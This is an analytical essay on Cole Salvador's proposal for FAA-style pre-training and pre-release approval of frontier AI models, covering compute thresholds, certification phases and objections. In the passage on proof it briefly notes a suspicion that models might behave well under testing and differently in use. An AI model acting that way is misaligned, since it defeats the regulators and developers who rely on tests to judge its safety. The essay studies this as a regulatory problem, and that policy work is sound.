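# Cole Salvador's "Certified Safe" proposal for approval regulation of frontier AI

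## The proposal and the aviation and drug regulators behind it

In the policy report *Certified Safe* (2024), Cole Salvador proposes that companies in the United States obtain a federal regulator's approval before training their largest artificial intelligence (AI) models, and again before putting them to use. He based the design mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves new types of aircraft, with some additions from how the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines. The common name for such proposals, "an FDA for AI", is therefore misleading here.

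Salvador wrote the report as a Harvard computer science undergraduate, during a summer fellowship at the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory, which studies threats to humanity's survival. He had worked with two Washington think tanks, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), according to an author note, Just Security's *Cole Salvador*. He later became a senior analyst for AI and emerging technology policy at the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, according to its staff page, AFPI's *Cole Salvador*. He wrote for Washington readers, which probably explains why so much of the argument concerns national security and the American lead over China.

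### Models, training and compute

The proposal concerns large language models, programs that take in and produce text and that run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Salvador counts a model as frontier AI if it is generally capable and performs near the best of its day, which in 2024 meant GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini. Developers create these models by training them, starting with pretraining, which takes up most of the computation. In this stage, the model learns from an enormous body of data, often a large share of the useful text on the internet. Fine-tuning then adapts it to a narrower job, such as answering questions helpfully. Training produces the model's weights, a huge set of numbers that determine how it behaves. Deployment means putting the model to use through a public website, paid access for other firms, or internal use by the developer's own staff.

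Salvador proposed requiring approval for any developer planning to train a model with more than 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP), a threshold he copied from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. This figure, called training compute, is the total number of arithmetic operations that training takes. A data center performing 10^20 operations per second at full capacity would need about eleven and a half days to reach the threshold. As far as Salvador knew, no developer had yet exceeded it. The best estimates for the largest model of the time, Google's Gemini Ultra, were on the order of 10^25 FLOP. He chose compute because it tracks risk fairly well and because developers can estimate it, and regulators can verify it, before training starts.

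### What approval regulation means

Salvador defines approval regulation as a scheme in which a firm cannot legally market a product, or in some cases even develop it, until a regulator explicitly approves it. To get approval, the firm must present experimental evidence that the product is safe.

Milder rules don't require a firm to wait for permission. A disclosure rule requires it to tell the public certain things about its product, and a registration rule requires it to tell the government. The 2023 executive order required reports from developers above the threshold but gave officials no veto. Salvador thinks such rules are too weak where the possible harm is very large.

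Under liability law, a firm can sell what it likes but must pay damages if someone proves that its negligence caused harm. The prospect of paying is supposed to make it careful. Salvador doubts that this would be enough for frontier AI. Nobody understands the models well enough to make negligence easy to prove, and a catastrophe could cost more than the responsible company owns, so the threat of damages would not reflect the full harm. He adds that courts are unlikely to hold a firm liable if it follows standard industry practice, so liability gives it little reason to invent better safety methods. He bases this last point on correspondence with Gabriel Weil, a legal scholar who wants tort law to be the centerpiece of AI governance. Their disagreement is partly about how far legislators could rewrite liability law, which Salvador leaves open. He would keep liability as a supplement to approval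 regulation.

### How the FDA approves a drug

"Certified Safe" opens with a drug disaster from 1937. That summer Harold Watkins, a chemist at the S.E. Massengill Company, developed a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a common treatment for strep infections. The company's laboratory checked its flavor, appearance and fragrance, but nobody tested it for toxicity. Massengill shipped 633 crates of "Elixir Sulfanilamide" around the country, mainly for children with strep throat. When doctors in Oklahoma reported deaths, an American Medical Association laboratory tested the elixir and found diethylene glycol, a deadly compound used as antifreeze. More than 100 people died, even though the FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to recover the remaining stock.

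The next year Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which required firms to submit evidence of a new drug's safety before selling it. The FDA had 60 days to refuse. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused birth defects, mostly abroad, Congress extended the period to 180 days and required clinical trials to test drugs' effectiveness as well as their safety.

A drug company begins with preclinical studies of dosage and toxicity. It then needs the FDA's clearance to test the drug on people, and typically runs three phases of clinical trials before approval, using the results of each phase to design the next. Together, the trials can take up to a decade. The company submits all its results in a new drug application, which a team of FDA experts reviews for six to ten months. The reviewers have wide freedom to inspect and ask questions. The agency keeps reviewing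 safety data after the drug goes on sale.

The Elixir case makes the argument look easier than it is, because a single toxicity test that chemists already knew how to do would have caught the poison. The right tests for AI are much less obvious. Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell, writing in the same month as Salvador, doubted that approval regulation fits a field without large samples and well-defined risks.

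### How the FAA certifies an aircraft

An aircraft maker such as Boeing or Airbus first consults the FAA about a proposed design, then formally applies for a type certificate. They establish a certification basis, which is the list of requirements the design must meet. Most of these come from the federal code and are very specific. One that Salvador quotes requires a twin-engine airliner to be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2 percent from 400 feet upward during takeoff. If a design has features the code does not cover, the FAA adds special conditions, of which the Airbus A380 had 32.

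The manufacturer plans tests for each requirement, runs them on prototypes on the ground and in the air, and uses the results to argue that the aircraft complies. FAA staff check the argument, repeat a sample of the tests and have FAA pilots fly the aircraft. If the FAA is satisfied, the manufacturer may produce and sell aircraft of that design. The FAA can still ground an approved design later, as it did with Boeing's 737-9 MAX after a panel blew out in flight in January 2024 (Salvador dates the grounding to March).

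Salvador takes nearly all of his scheme's mechanisms from this process: the gates that a project needs approval to pass, the negotiated list of requirements, the special conditions, the test plan, and the expert board that oversees large projects. A separate FAA procedure for certifying factories gave him the idea of certifying data centers. From the FDA he takes mostly powers and resources, such as broad authority to inspect a firm's data and premises, and industry fees that help fund the regulator. He relies more on aviation because an aircraft project resembles a model project more closely than a drug trial does. A decade of sequential trials would hardly suit an industry whose developers, by his count, release a new generation of models every one or two years.

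### Why he thinks the method suits AI

Salvador first argues that AI developers work in stages, much as aircraft makers do. They design a model, spend months and a great deal of money producing a version they can test, experiment on it, release it and continue to monitor it. A regulator can require approval between these stages without asking firms to reorganize. He describes the industry as it was in 2024 and expects the details to change as the industry does.

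There are also few models to review. The FAA's certification service employs more than 1,400 engineers, inspectors, test pilots and other specialists. Salvador thinks an AI regulator could work with a smaller staff, because training a leading model already cost over $100 million and only a handful of firms could pay for it. This holds only while the compute threshold excludes smaller projects, and he expects falling costs to make the threshold less effective.

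Developers know far more about their models than the government or the public does, and in a mostly unregulated industry they have little reason to share what they know. Requiring approval gives them a reason, because they lose the right to sell if they withhold information. Approval also gives officials fine control over which products reach the public and on what terms. This control is most useful where society will tolerate very little risk, so how strong this argument is depends on whether one accepts that frontier models could do catastrophic harm. Salvador does, citing help with biological weapons, military uses and loss of human control.

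His remaining argument concerns theft. A model's weights amount to a single computer file, and anyone who copies that file has the model without paying to train it. A foreign state could steal it as soon as training ends, before the developer releases the model, and RAND researchers had concluded that security at the time was inadequate against such attackers. A check at the point of sale would come too late to prevent this, so Salvador goes beyond his aviation model. He wants developers to need permission before training begins, and he wants training supervised more closely than the FAA supervises the building of prototypes, though he allows that a first version of the scheme might cover only release.

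Salvador also argues that the regulator must be able to recall a model, because new behavior can surface after release. He says a regulator with that power is "an approval regulator in all but name." That conclusion seems hasty, because the core of his own definition is an obligation to demonstrate safety beforehand, and a power to recall products does not create that obligation.

### The safety record and the 737 MAX

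Much of the proposal's appeal depends on the FAA's success. Salvador writes that American commercial aviation has had only two deaths since 2010, with over ten million flights a year. His source for the deaths is federal accident statistics that end in 2022. The death count also depends on pilot training, maintenance, air traffic control and much else, so it does not measure how much certification contributes to safety. It also excludes two accidents abroad that bear directly on certification.

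The FAA certified the first Boeing 737 MAX on March 8, 2017, by amending its 1967 approval of the original 737. On October 29, 2018, a MAX operated by Indonesia's Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, and on March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa. The crashes killed 346 people. After an 18-month inquiry by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, its Democratic staff described in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) how the same new software, MCAS, contributed to both crashes. A faulty sensor misreported the angle at which the aircraft met the air, and MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down until the pilots lost control.

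Boeing had let MCAS act on a single sensor. It had not classed the system as safety-critical, a classification that would have brought closer FAA scrutiny, and it had got the FAA to agree to remove references to MCAS from the pilots' operating manual. The officials who agreed did not know that Boeing had just given the software more power over the aircraft. Lion Air made mistakes too. The captain of the aircraft's previous flight had not recorded how his crew regained control after the same fault. But the inquiry's staff put the main blame on Boeing's design and on "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. If so, an aircraft could meet the listed requirements and still be unsafe, which is worrying for a scheme built around such a list.

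The record has also worsened since Salvador wrote. On January 29, 2025, a regional jet flying for American Airlines collided with an Army helicopter near Reagan National Airport, outside Washington, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. The accident has little bearing on type certification, because it raised questions about how controllers and pilots keep aircraft apart in crowded airspace and hardly any about whether the FAA should have approved the jet's design. But the FAA also runs air traffic control, so the accident does weaken its standing as a model safety agency more generally.

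Salvador cites the MAX in his discussion of fraud, as a case of a firm sidestepping tests and concealing what it knew. He suggests that AI developers would have less reason to try this because they need new approvals more often than aircraft makers do. He does not compare the MAX with the record of two deaths.

The inquiry's findings about delegation are the most relevant to Salvador's design. The FAA allows certain Boeing employees, called authorized representatives, to check on its behalf that designs comply with its rules. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure documented four instances on the MAX program in which representatives failed to look after the FAA's interests. In 2013 one of them agreed to a plan to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and pilot training. Four representatives knew that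 in 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated in a simulator, a condition the pilot judged catastrophic. Federal guidelines assume a response within four seconds. The committee found no evidence that any of the four told the FAA.

Not all of this broke the rules, and some of it may have resulted more from pressure than bad faith. In a 2016 survey by Boeing, 39 percent of the representatives who responded perceived "undue pressure". In a draft survey of FAA safety staff, 43 percent of respondents believed the agency delegated too much certification work to industry.

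To work around the government's shortage of AI experts, Salvador suggests that the regulator pass much of the work to applicants, for example by requesting automated evaluations from more trusted developers. Only senior officials would then need rare technical skills. The FAA's delegation went further than this. Applicants produce most of the test data under any approval scheme, but Boeing's representatives also helped to judge, for the FAA, whether Boeing had complied. Still, a regulator with a few experts at the top would depend on the developer to tell it which results mattered, which is where the MAX certification broke down. Salvador's safeguards include repeating a secret sample of the tests, building up a private stock of the regulator's own tests, and protecting whistleblowers. The first two should work reasonably well against faked results, but less well against a firm that presents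 a dangerous new feature as a minor change, because officials will not think to test a feature they do not know about. Much would then depend on an employee being willing to speak up.

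## The five phases from planning to deployment

A hypothetical regulator, the Federal AI Administration (FAIA), would run Salvador's scheme. He places it in the Department of Energy only for concreteness, and he thinks the scheme would work as well under the Commerce Department or a new agency. The FAIA would certify the model itself, and other rules would cover the products that other firms build with it.

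*Certified Safe* divides each project into five phases. Each of the first four ends with a gate, where the project stops until the FAIA approves a document or an action.

| Phase | Main documents | What the developer may do after the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Ideation | Compute report | Apply to train, or leave the process if the model is small |
| Before Training | Training Authorization | Start training |
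| Training | Certification Basis; Project-Specific Certification Plan | Start the formal safety tests |
| Compliance Showing and Finding | Model deployment card; instructions for continued safety | Release the model on the card's terms |
| Post-Deployment | Incident and test reports | No further gate, but the FAIA can withdraw approval |

An invented model, Heron, can serve as an example. All the figures for Heron are illustrative, and none of them come from Salvador.

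### Ideation

This phase begins soon after a developer releases its previous model, while its researchers are still collecting ideas for the next one. The developer and the FAIA talk informally about which features and abilities they expect they can show to be safe. They can start working out how to test new features long before the model exists. They also sketch a timetable, working back from the developer's preferred release date.

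The only formal document is a report of how much compute the developer plans to use, counting pretraining and fine-tuning together. Most projects fall below the threshold of 10^26 FLOP and leave the process here. Salvador would let officials include a model slightly below the threshold, or a smaller one with a new kind of architecture or unusual expected abilities. That seems sensible, since compute is only a rough guide to risk, but a developer just under the threshold could not be sure it was exempt without asking. Heron's developer reports 3 × 10^26 FLOP, which is clearly above the threshold.

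### Before Training

The FAIA first decides whether the project needs a certification board. Salvador expects nearly every project that gets this far to need one, except perhaps small changes to existing models. The board consists of the senior FAIA officials and inspectors on the project, independent machine learning experts, and any consultants it asks for.

Salvador borrows the board from aviation but gives it more authority. In its order on type certification, the FAA defines its own board as a management team that explains the process to the applicant, resolves significant problems and sets the schedule. Salvador's board approves or rejects the developer's documents at each gate, including the last, and can stop a training run. It also decides how involved to be, based on the developer's experience, the novelty of the design and how soon the developer wants to release the model.

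Once the developer has a final design, it writes a Training Authorization Application in five parts. The first describes the model's architecture, its training data and the setting in which the developer plans to deploy it. The developer also marks what it considers a trade secret. The second part gives a timetable and the exact number of operations for pretraining and for each kind of fine-tuning. Heron's developer will use a data center that can perform 10^20 operations per second. If it averages 40 percent of that capacity, training will take about 87 days.

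The third part contains checkpoint capability estimates, which Salvador invented. A checkpoint is a saved copy of an unfinished model, which the developer can test much like the finished one. Before training starts, the developer predicts how the model will score at several checkpoints, gives an error range for each prediction, and supports it with data and arguments. The developer can use scaling laws, which are formulas that predict a model's error on its training task from the amount of compute and data, and then use other methods to convert the predicted error into predicted abilities. Salvador concedes in a footnote that these methods may not reveal abilities that emerge suddenly, which are arguably the ones a regulator would most want to know about in advance.

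Suppose the best existing model scores 78 out of 100 on a broad test of ability. Heron's developer predicts scores of 60 ± 5 one third of the way through training, 70 ± 5 at two thirds, and 80 ± 6 at the end.

These predictions determine how strict the rest of the application must be. In the fourth part, the developer sets out its safety measures for the training period, which should include frequent tests for dangerous abilities. It might run tests that need few resources very often and the full set less often. The measures must be in place before training starts and include a "safety buffer", meaning they would still be adequate for a model somewhat more capable than the developer expects.

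The fifth part covers security. The FAIA can certify a data center for a particular project, or certify it in advance up to a level that depends on which attackers it can keep out. Similar requirements apply anywhere else the developer stores the model, to employees' access credentials, and to the code employees use to work with the model. Since the developer expects Heron to be only slightly better than existing models, the board accepts a data center that can resist criminal gangs but probably not a foreign intelligence service.

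The board can demand any information it needs to check the application, and it can bring in more experts. It examines the predictions most closely, and if it cannot confirm that the reasoning behind them is sound, the application will probably fail. If the board is satisfied, the FAIA issues the Training Authorization, which records the approved design, timetable, compute, data centers, predictions and safeguards. The developer can then notify the FAIA and begin training. A developer that later misses a deadline in the timetable may have to wait longer for its final certificate.

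### Training: watching the run

Training a frontier model takes several months, and Salvador proposes using that time to plan the safety tests. While one FAIA team monitors the training, another can work with the developer on the requirements for release.

The monitoring team inspects the safeguards and checks that the training run matches the authorization in scale, data and operations. It focuses mainly on the checkpoints. The developer tests each one after using fine-tuning or another technique to bring out its capabilities, because a raw checkpoint may look less capable than it is.

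On day 29, one third of the way through, Heron scores 72. That is 7 points above the top of the predicted range, so the developer must revise its later predictions. It now predicts scores of 82 at two thirds and 90 at the end, each plus or minus 5. It does not have to explain the surprise, since Salvador accepts that it may be unable to. To restore confidence, it can show that its revised predictions come true, or argue that the new abilities are no cause for concern. The first method seems weaker than he suggests. Accurate predictions would show that the developer understands how fast Heron is improving, but Heron could be improving predictably at something dangerous.

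Safety and security requirements must also become stricter when the new predictions are much higher than the old ones. A model that scores 90 would be far ahead of anything on the market, which would make it a more attractive target for theft. The board therefore requires a data center that can resist state attackers and orders the full set of safety tests weekly instead of every two weeks.

Salvador gives the board two grounds for pausing a run. The first covers extreme cases, such as a model that already matches the best in the world a third of the way through training and is likely to get much better. Heron's 72 is below the existing record of 78, so this ground does not apply, though a score of 79 might have been enough. The second allows a pause if the board thinks it would probably not have authorized the run given the revised predictions and present circumstances. This ground applies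 to Heron, because the board would not have approved a model with a predicted score of 90 in a data center that a foreign state could break into. The board stops the run for three weeks while the developer improves security. After training resumes, Heron scores 84 at two thirds and 89 at the end, both within the revised ranges.

The developer's low prediction for Heron has led to a three-week delay and closer scrutiny. If the developer had predicted 90 from the start, it would have avoided the delay but would have had to pay for the stronger security before training. If Heron had then reached only 80, much of that money would have been wasted. Salvador hopes that these consequences will push developers to predict accurately and to find better ways of predicting.

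But a developer that fears the delay from predicting too low more than the expense of predicting too high would do best to predict high, which at least errs toward safety. One that is short of money might gamble on a low prediction. A developer could also avoid ever being wrong by predicting a very wide range. Salvador would allow wide ranges for particularly novel models, as long as the developer refines them during training, but he doesn't say whether the safeguards should match the middle of the range or the top. If they only had to match the middle, plus the safety buffer, a developer could easily avoid both the delay and the expense by predicting a wide range.

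### Training: writing the requirements

While Heron trains, the FAIA and the developer also work on the Certification Basis, the list of requirements the model must meet before release. The FAIA is mainly responsible for it. Salvador's example of an exact requirement is the 1.2 percent climb rule for airliners. The current text, *Takeoff path* in the eCFR, requires the airplane to manage this climb with its most critical engine inoperative, so an engineer can measure the gradient under set conditions and determine whether the airplane passes.

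General rules of this kind cannot cover every design. For example, one of the A380's 32 special conditions covered the stairs between the two passenger decks. The FAA limited it to that aircraft's "novel or unusual design features" instead of making it a rule for all airplanes.

The FAIA would likewise start from a federal code for all models. The code would cover social harms, such as bias and misinformation, as well as catastrophic ones, and its requirements would vary with a model's planned use. For example, a model used only by a developer's trusted employees might face fewer requirements about bias than a public chatbot. Officials would then add special conditions for anything unusual they learn about a model during its training. In Salvador's example, a model that turns out to be able to browse the internet by itself might have to obey robots.txt files, in which website owners say which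 pages automated visitors may open. Heron is such a model, and its special condition requires it to obey these files in 99.5 percent of trial visits.

*Certified Safe* sets three criteria for a good list of requirements. Each requirement should be demonstrable, meaning that a reliable test for it exists or soon will. The test should rarely fail a model that meets the requirement, and it should rarely pass one that doesn't. Salvador gives no acceptable error rates, and even small errors add up over a long list. Suppose Heron meets 40 requirements, and each test independently has a 1 percent chance of wrongly failing it. Heron would still fail at least one test about a third of the time.

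Requirements should also be specific and as quantitative as possible. For example, a public model might have to keep its harmful answers below a set limit on BBQ, a standard set of questions for measuring social bias. The list should be comprehensive enough to give high confidence that a model meeting every requirement is ready for release. One way to do this is threat modeling, in which experts list the ways a model could cause harm and write requirements to address each. Salvador would add public comments, discussions between agencies and commissioned studies to catch what the experts miss.

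Salvador recognizes that these aims can conflict, because a list of very specific requirements may omit something important and still give "an illusion of safety assurance". He suggests that early lists favor broad principles while regulators are inexperienced and models are poorly understood. This is probably realistic, but compliance with broad principles is harder to demonstrate, so the first certificates would depend heavily on the board's judgment.

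Salvador leaves the list to policymakers and researchers, and says an adequate one would probably be longer than his whole report. The most important document in the scheme has therefore not been written, and it is far from certain that anyone can write it.

The developer takes the lead on the Project-Specific Certification Plan, which sets out the tests, schedules and procedures for showing that the model meets each requirement. The FAA's document of the same name also includes the FAA's own plan for managing the project. Salvador says officials should be able to see from a good plan that the model will have met every requirement if it passes all the tests. The FAIA would publish guidance on acceptable tests for common requirements, so that each developer doesn't have to design them from scratch.

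To pass the gate, the developer must submit the list, the plan and a final version of the model for the FAIA to verify. By agreeing to the list, the FAIA accepts that a model meeting every item on it is ready for the planned use.

### Compliance Showing and Finding

Developers already set aside time before release for red teaming, in which testers try to attack or misuse a model to find its weaknesses. Salvador's proposal would turn this period into a formal examination. The developer runs the experiments in the plan and uses the results to argue that the model meets each requirement, and the FAIA checks both the results and the arguments. To save time, the developer submits each piece of evidence as soon as it is ready.

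The experiments should look for the worst the model could do in the planned setting. If customers will be able to fine-tune Heron, for example, the testers should fine-tune it too. They should also account for scaffolding, which is software that gets more out of a model without changing it, such as by asking a question many times and keeping the best answer. Experiments that might provoke dangerous behavior should be run in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. The board decides which experiments its staff will observe and whether the staff should help design them.

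Developers can show that they meet some requirements with a score on one test. Other requirements are too abstract for that, so the developer must combine several kinds of evidence into an argument. Salvador suggests Goal Structuring Notation, a format engineers have used for submarines, railways and aircraft. It lays out the argument as a tree, with the requirement at the top, smaller claims below it and evidence under each claim.

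Suppose that Heron must not give an untrained person significant help in making a biological weapon. The developer could divide the claim that Heron meets this requirement by kind of help, such as finding dangerous information, planning laboratory work or correcting failed experiments, and attach test results to each branch. Another branch would need to show that Heron's refusals hold up when users try to trick it. The evidence for each claim in such a tree is easy to check, but a missing branch is much harder to notice, which is one reason to have independent experts on the board.

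To check the developer's work, the FAIA gets full access to the trained model, including its weights, so it can repeat any experiment the developer can run. Repeating all of them would usually take too long, so it repeats a representative sample. It can also inspect the sites and run new experiments.

Heron obeys robots.txt files in only 97 percent of trial visits, below the required 99.5 percent. The board can ask for more evidence or decide that Heron in its present form cannot meet the requirement. If the board decides that it cannot, the developer could fine-tune the model again, but this might change its behavior elsewhere, so the developer would have to repeat a large sample of the earlier tests. Salvador expects some developers to prefer changing the planned use instead. Heron's developer removes web browsing from the public release, so the requirement no longer applies. This is a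 reasonable solution when the danger depends on how people use the model. It would not help against theft, because a thief with the weights could ignore any limits on the release.

When Heron has met all the remaining requirements, the board meets to consider its overall safety. It's unclear what the board could do if a model met every requirement but still looked unsafe, since the FAIA had already accepted that meeting them would be enough. Salvador gives the board the final decision, so it could presumably refuse approval, but the developer would have good reason to complain.

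If the board approves, the FAIA issues a model deployment card, which states exactly where and how the developer may deploy the model. Any other deployment is illegal. The card can also require emergency shutdown procedures, outside monitoring, human oversight and security at the sites that run the model. Heron's card permits a public website and paid access for other firms, both run from two named data centers and without web browsing.

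### Post-Deployment

The card comes with instructions for continued safety, which set out the developer's duties for as long as the model is in use. Salvador would not require regular renewal, since frontier AI advances so quickly. But the developer and the FAIA must periodically retest the model with the latest techniques, because scaffolding invented after release can make an old model more capable.

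If these tests or ordinary use reveal a weakness, the developer can fine-tune the model to fix it. The developer must tell the FAIA and, depending on how significant the change is, may have to repeat a sample of the tests while the model stays in use. This is more lenient than the rule before approval, which is understandable because developers often need to fix security problems quickly. But after enough small changes, the model in use may differ considerably from the one the board examined.

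Developers would also have to report incidents in which a model causes harm or nearly does, and the FAIA would keep a central database of them, as the FAA and FDA do. Salvador sets no deadline for these reports, but state laws have since done so. California's SB 53 allows 15 days, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, allows 72 hours, according to *Frontier AI regulations*, a guide by the AI evaluation group METR.

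FAIA inspectors visit the developer's sites to check that the developer is keeping to the card, and they visit more often for riskier models. If they found Heron running in a third data center that the card doesn't name, the FAIA could fine the developer, suspend the certificate until the developer moves the model, or revoke the certificate.

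## The main objections: coverage, proof, compliance and delay

Nearly a third of *Certified Safe* is about problems with Salvador's own scheme. He lists thirteen challenges and grades twelve of them. He calls a challenge "deep" if it certainly needs much more work before approval regulation can succeed, "shallow" if it is probably no serious barrier, and "blurry" if it could turn out either way. He does not grade the remaining challenge, which is whether a different approach, such as liability or private regulators, would work better. The table sorts the twelve graded challenges by the question they raise.

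| Question | Deep | Blurry | Shallow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Decay of the compute threshold | | Too many firms to regulate |
| Proof | Writing a complete list of requirements; showing that a model meets them | Putting numbers on risks | |
| Compliance | Unapproved deployment | Faked test results; neglect of required safeguards | Unapproved training |
| Delay | Slower American progress | Hiring experts | Burdens on small and new firms |

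These are one author's judgments from August 2024, and at least one of the shallow challenges looks deeper now.

### Coverage: which models need approval

The threshold of 10^26 FLOP comes from President Biden's executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Salvador calls it tentative and thinks a higher one might be enough. Paul Scharre (2024), in *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation*, explains that the Biden administration had no evidence that models of this size were dangerous. It chose a figure about five times the estimated training compute of GPT-4, so that the order would cover only models larger than any then known. That was reasonable for an order that only required companies to report, but it is weak support for Salvador's proposal, which uses the same figure to decide who needs permission.

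Salvador counts the compute from both pretraining and fine-tuning toward the threshold, but how to count it is still open to dispute. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) identifies no standard method and only two public sets of guidelines, one of them from an industry group. A developer might ask, for instance, whether to include the compute an older model used to generate training data. An unusual architecture such as Mamba may also get better performance from the same compute. Officials could still call in a smaller model with such a design, but only if they heard about it in time.

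The threshold also becomes less useful with age. Salvador uses estimates that the compute needed for a given capability halves about every eight months, while the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years. Over four years, better methods reduce the compute needed by a factor of 64 (six halvings) and better chips reduce its price by a factor of 4, so the same capability becomes 256 times cheaper. Matching a model that cost $150 million to train in 2024 would cost about $0.6 million in 2028. Scharre, using slightly slower rates, puts the 2028 cost at just under $1 million, which Salvador rounds to $1 million.

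A single data center chip cost about $30,000 at the time. Salvador concludes that unless the FAIA raised the threshold, it would end up regulating "any actor with even a few chips at its disposal."

This doesn't follow. The $0.6 million would buy the *capability* that took 10^26 FLOP in 2024, but by 2028 a developer could reach that capability with about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, far below the threshold. Performing 10^26 operations would still be expensive, and Scharre expects the cost of a run this size to fall only from $155 million in 2024 to $30 million in 2029. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip when Salvador wrote, can perform roughly 10^15 operations per second. At 40 percent of that speed, one chip would take almost 8,000 years to reach the threshold, and finishing in 100 days would take about 29,000 chips.

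If the threshold is fixed, the main risk is that capable models escape review, as Salvador also recognizes. Small developers would be covered only if the FAIA kept lowering the threshold to follow capability. Even then, "a few chips" exaggerates the problem for 2028, because 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP would still take about 450 H100s running for 100 days. Small companies and some universities could manage that, but hobbyists could not.

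Models that escape the threshold are a problem only to the extent that they are dangerous. If models at the 2024 level are harmless, the FAIA can ignore them. Scharre also points out that a fixed threshold would still cover the best later models for some time. He expects the best models to reach 10^28 FLOP in the late 2020s, and developers would then need about five years of improvements in methods to match them with 10^26 FLOP. Keeping the threshold fixed is therefore more defensible than Salvador suggests.

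The threshold would still cover more models each year, because the leading developers keep training larger ones. The research group Epoch AI records xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model over the threshold. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. That is nearly 60 new models a year worldwide, while Salvador expects the FAIA to start no more than a few projects a year. If the FAIA lowered the threshold to 10^25 FLOP, the figure in the EU's AI Act, it would cover many more models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 above that level by the end of 2028.

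Outsiders cannot say reliably how many models exceed 10^26 FLOP today. An Epoch AI list from around mid-2025 put only two above that level, Grok-3 and, speculatively, Claude Opus 4. It gave no estimate for several other likely candidates. Since then, developers have increasingly withheld the dataset sizes and parameter counts that outsiders use to estimate compute, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). A regulator could demand these figures. The same report describes the most capable systems as increasingly concentrated in a few organizations, which supports Salvador's view that the number of *firms* will stay manageable.

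Releases have also come faster than the one or two years per generation that Salvador assumed. Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude 4 in May 2025, about one every five months. Not every release requires a new pretraining run. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. If the FAIA counted this way, it would have fewer models to review, but a developer could then release a much more capable version as a modification of an earlier model.

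Salvador suggests letting the FAIA raise or lower the threshold as it learns. It could also set several thresholds, with simple reporting above the lowest and full certification only above the highest. Tiers would reduce the work, but officials would still have to decide where to set the highest threshold. That would be difficult for the same reason they need a threshold at all, which is that they don't know which models are dangerous.

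Compute also seems to be a weaker guide to capability than it was. The largest training run that Epoch AI knew of in July 2026 was Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Yet Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that reviewers did not find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. It also describes companies using large amounts of compute to test training methods before they commit to a big run. Salvador's threshold does not count those experiments. *Training Compute Thresholds* still defends compute as the most suitable measure available, because it tracks risk and outsiders can check it early. Compute may be the most suitable of the measures that apply to a single model.

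Another option, from a proposal published by the Carnegie Endowment (2025), is to place duties on a frontier developer as a company once its spending on AI research and development passes a set amount. Total spending includes experiments, and a developer could not avoid the rules by splitting one large run into several smaller ones. The exact amount might not matter much, because the leaders spend so much more than everyone else. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure was almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023.

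But a spending rule doesn't determine which of a company's models officials should examine, and it misses a small developer that builds something dangerous cheaply. The best fix for Salvador's scheme is probably to choose companies by their spending, and then choose which of their models to examine by compute and early test results.

### Proof: whether tests can show that a model is safe

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, ask what conditions make drug approval work and whether frontier AI meets them. Carpenter is a Harvard political scientist who wrote a major history of the FDA. Drug approval relies partly on the product staying the same. Every patient who takes a drug takes the same molecule, so the FDA can combine evidence from thousands of patients. An AI model changes whenever someone fine-tunes it or builds new software around it, so it is hard to say when it has become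 a new product or whether evidence about one version applies to the next.

The FDA also knows roughly what can go wrong. Many drugs strain the liver, for example, so companies test for liver damage, and it occurs often enough in large trials for statisticians to estimate the risk. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that anyone can yet assign probabilities to the worst harms from AI, or even list them. They warn of the "Lucretius problem", the tendency to assume that nothing can be worse than what has already happened. In their example, financial supervisors before the 2008 crisis tested how institutions would cope with bad scenarios, but did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

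They do not claim to have shown that approval regulation is impossible for AI. Drug regulation developed over decades, and the American law of 1906 only let the government act against drugs already on sale. They think AI regulators could likewise learn from lighter rules before adopting stricter ones. But they admit that this gradual approach is poor if the first serious failure could be catastrophic.

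Salvador accepts most of their paper. The FAA can require a space launch to keep expected casualties at or below 0.0001, and he agrees that nobody could calculate such a figure for an AI model. But he replies that regulators may not need one. They could instead require developers to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. They could also gather data quickly by running models in sandboxes, which might make up for some of the decades of experience that other regulators have.

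The sandbox idea has some merit because a developer can easily get large samples by running the same model a million times, which no drug company can do with a patient. But those samples cover only situations that the testers thought of, and Carpenter and Ezell worry mainly about the situations that testers miss. Some researchers also suspect that training could teach advanced models to behave well when tested and differently in use, which more runs of the same test would not reveal.

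A model can change after approval, but Salvador's model deployment card ties approval to one model in one setting, and significant changes can lead to new tests. This should work reasonably well while the model stays on the developer's servers. It would not work if the developer published the weights, because anyone could then alter the model without telling the FAIA.

Salvador considers writing the list of requirements perhaps the most threatening challenge. The difficulty is foreseeing what the list must cover, not its length, since the FAA's rules for airliners already contain thousands of conditions. One requires a way for a flight attendant to enter the cockpit if the pilots become incapacitated, a situation somebody had to imagine before the rule could be written. Aviation has had about a century to collect such cases, compared with a few years for frontier AI. Harms can also come from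 a combination of failures that experts would consider minor individually. Salvador mainly calls for more research, which is honest but does not resolve the objection.

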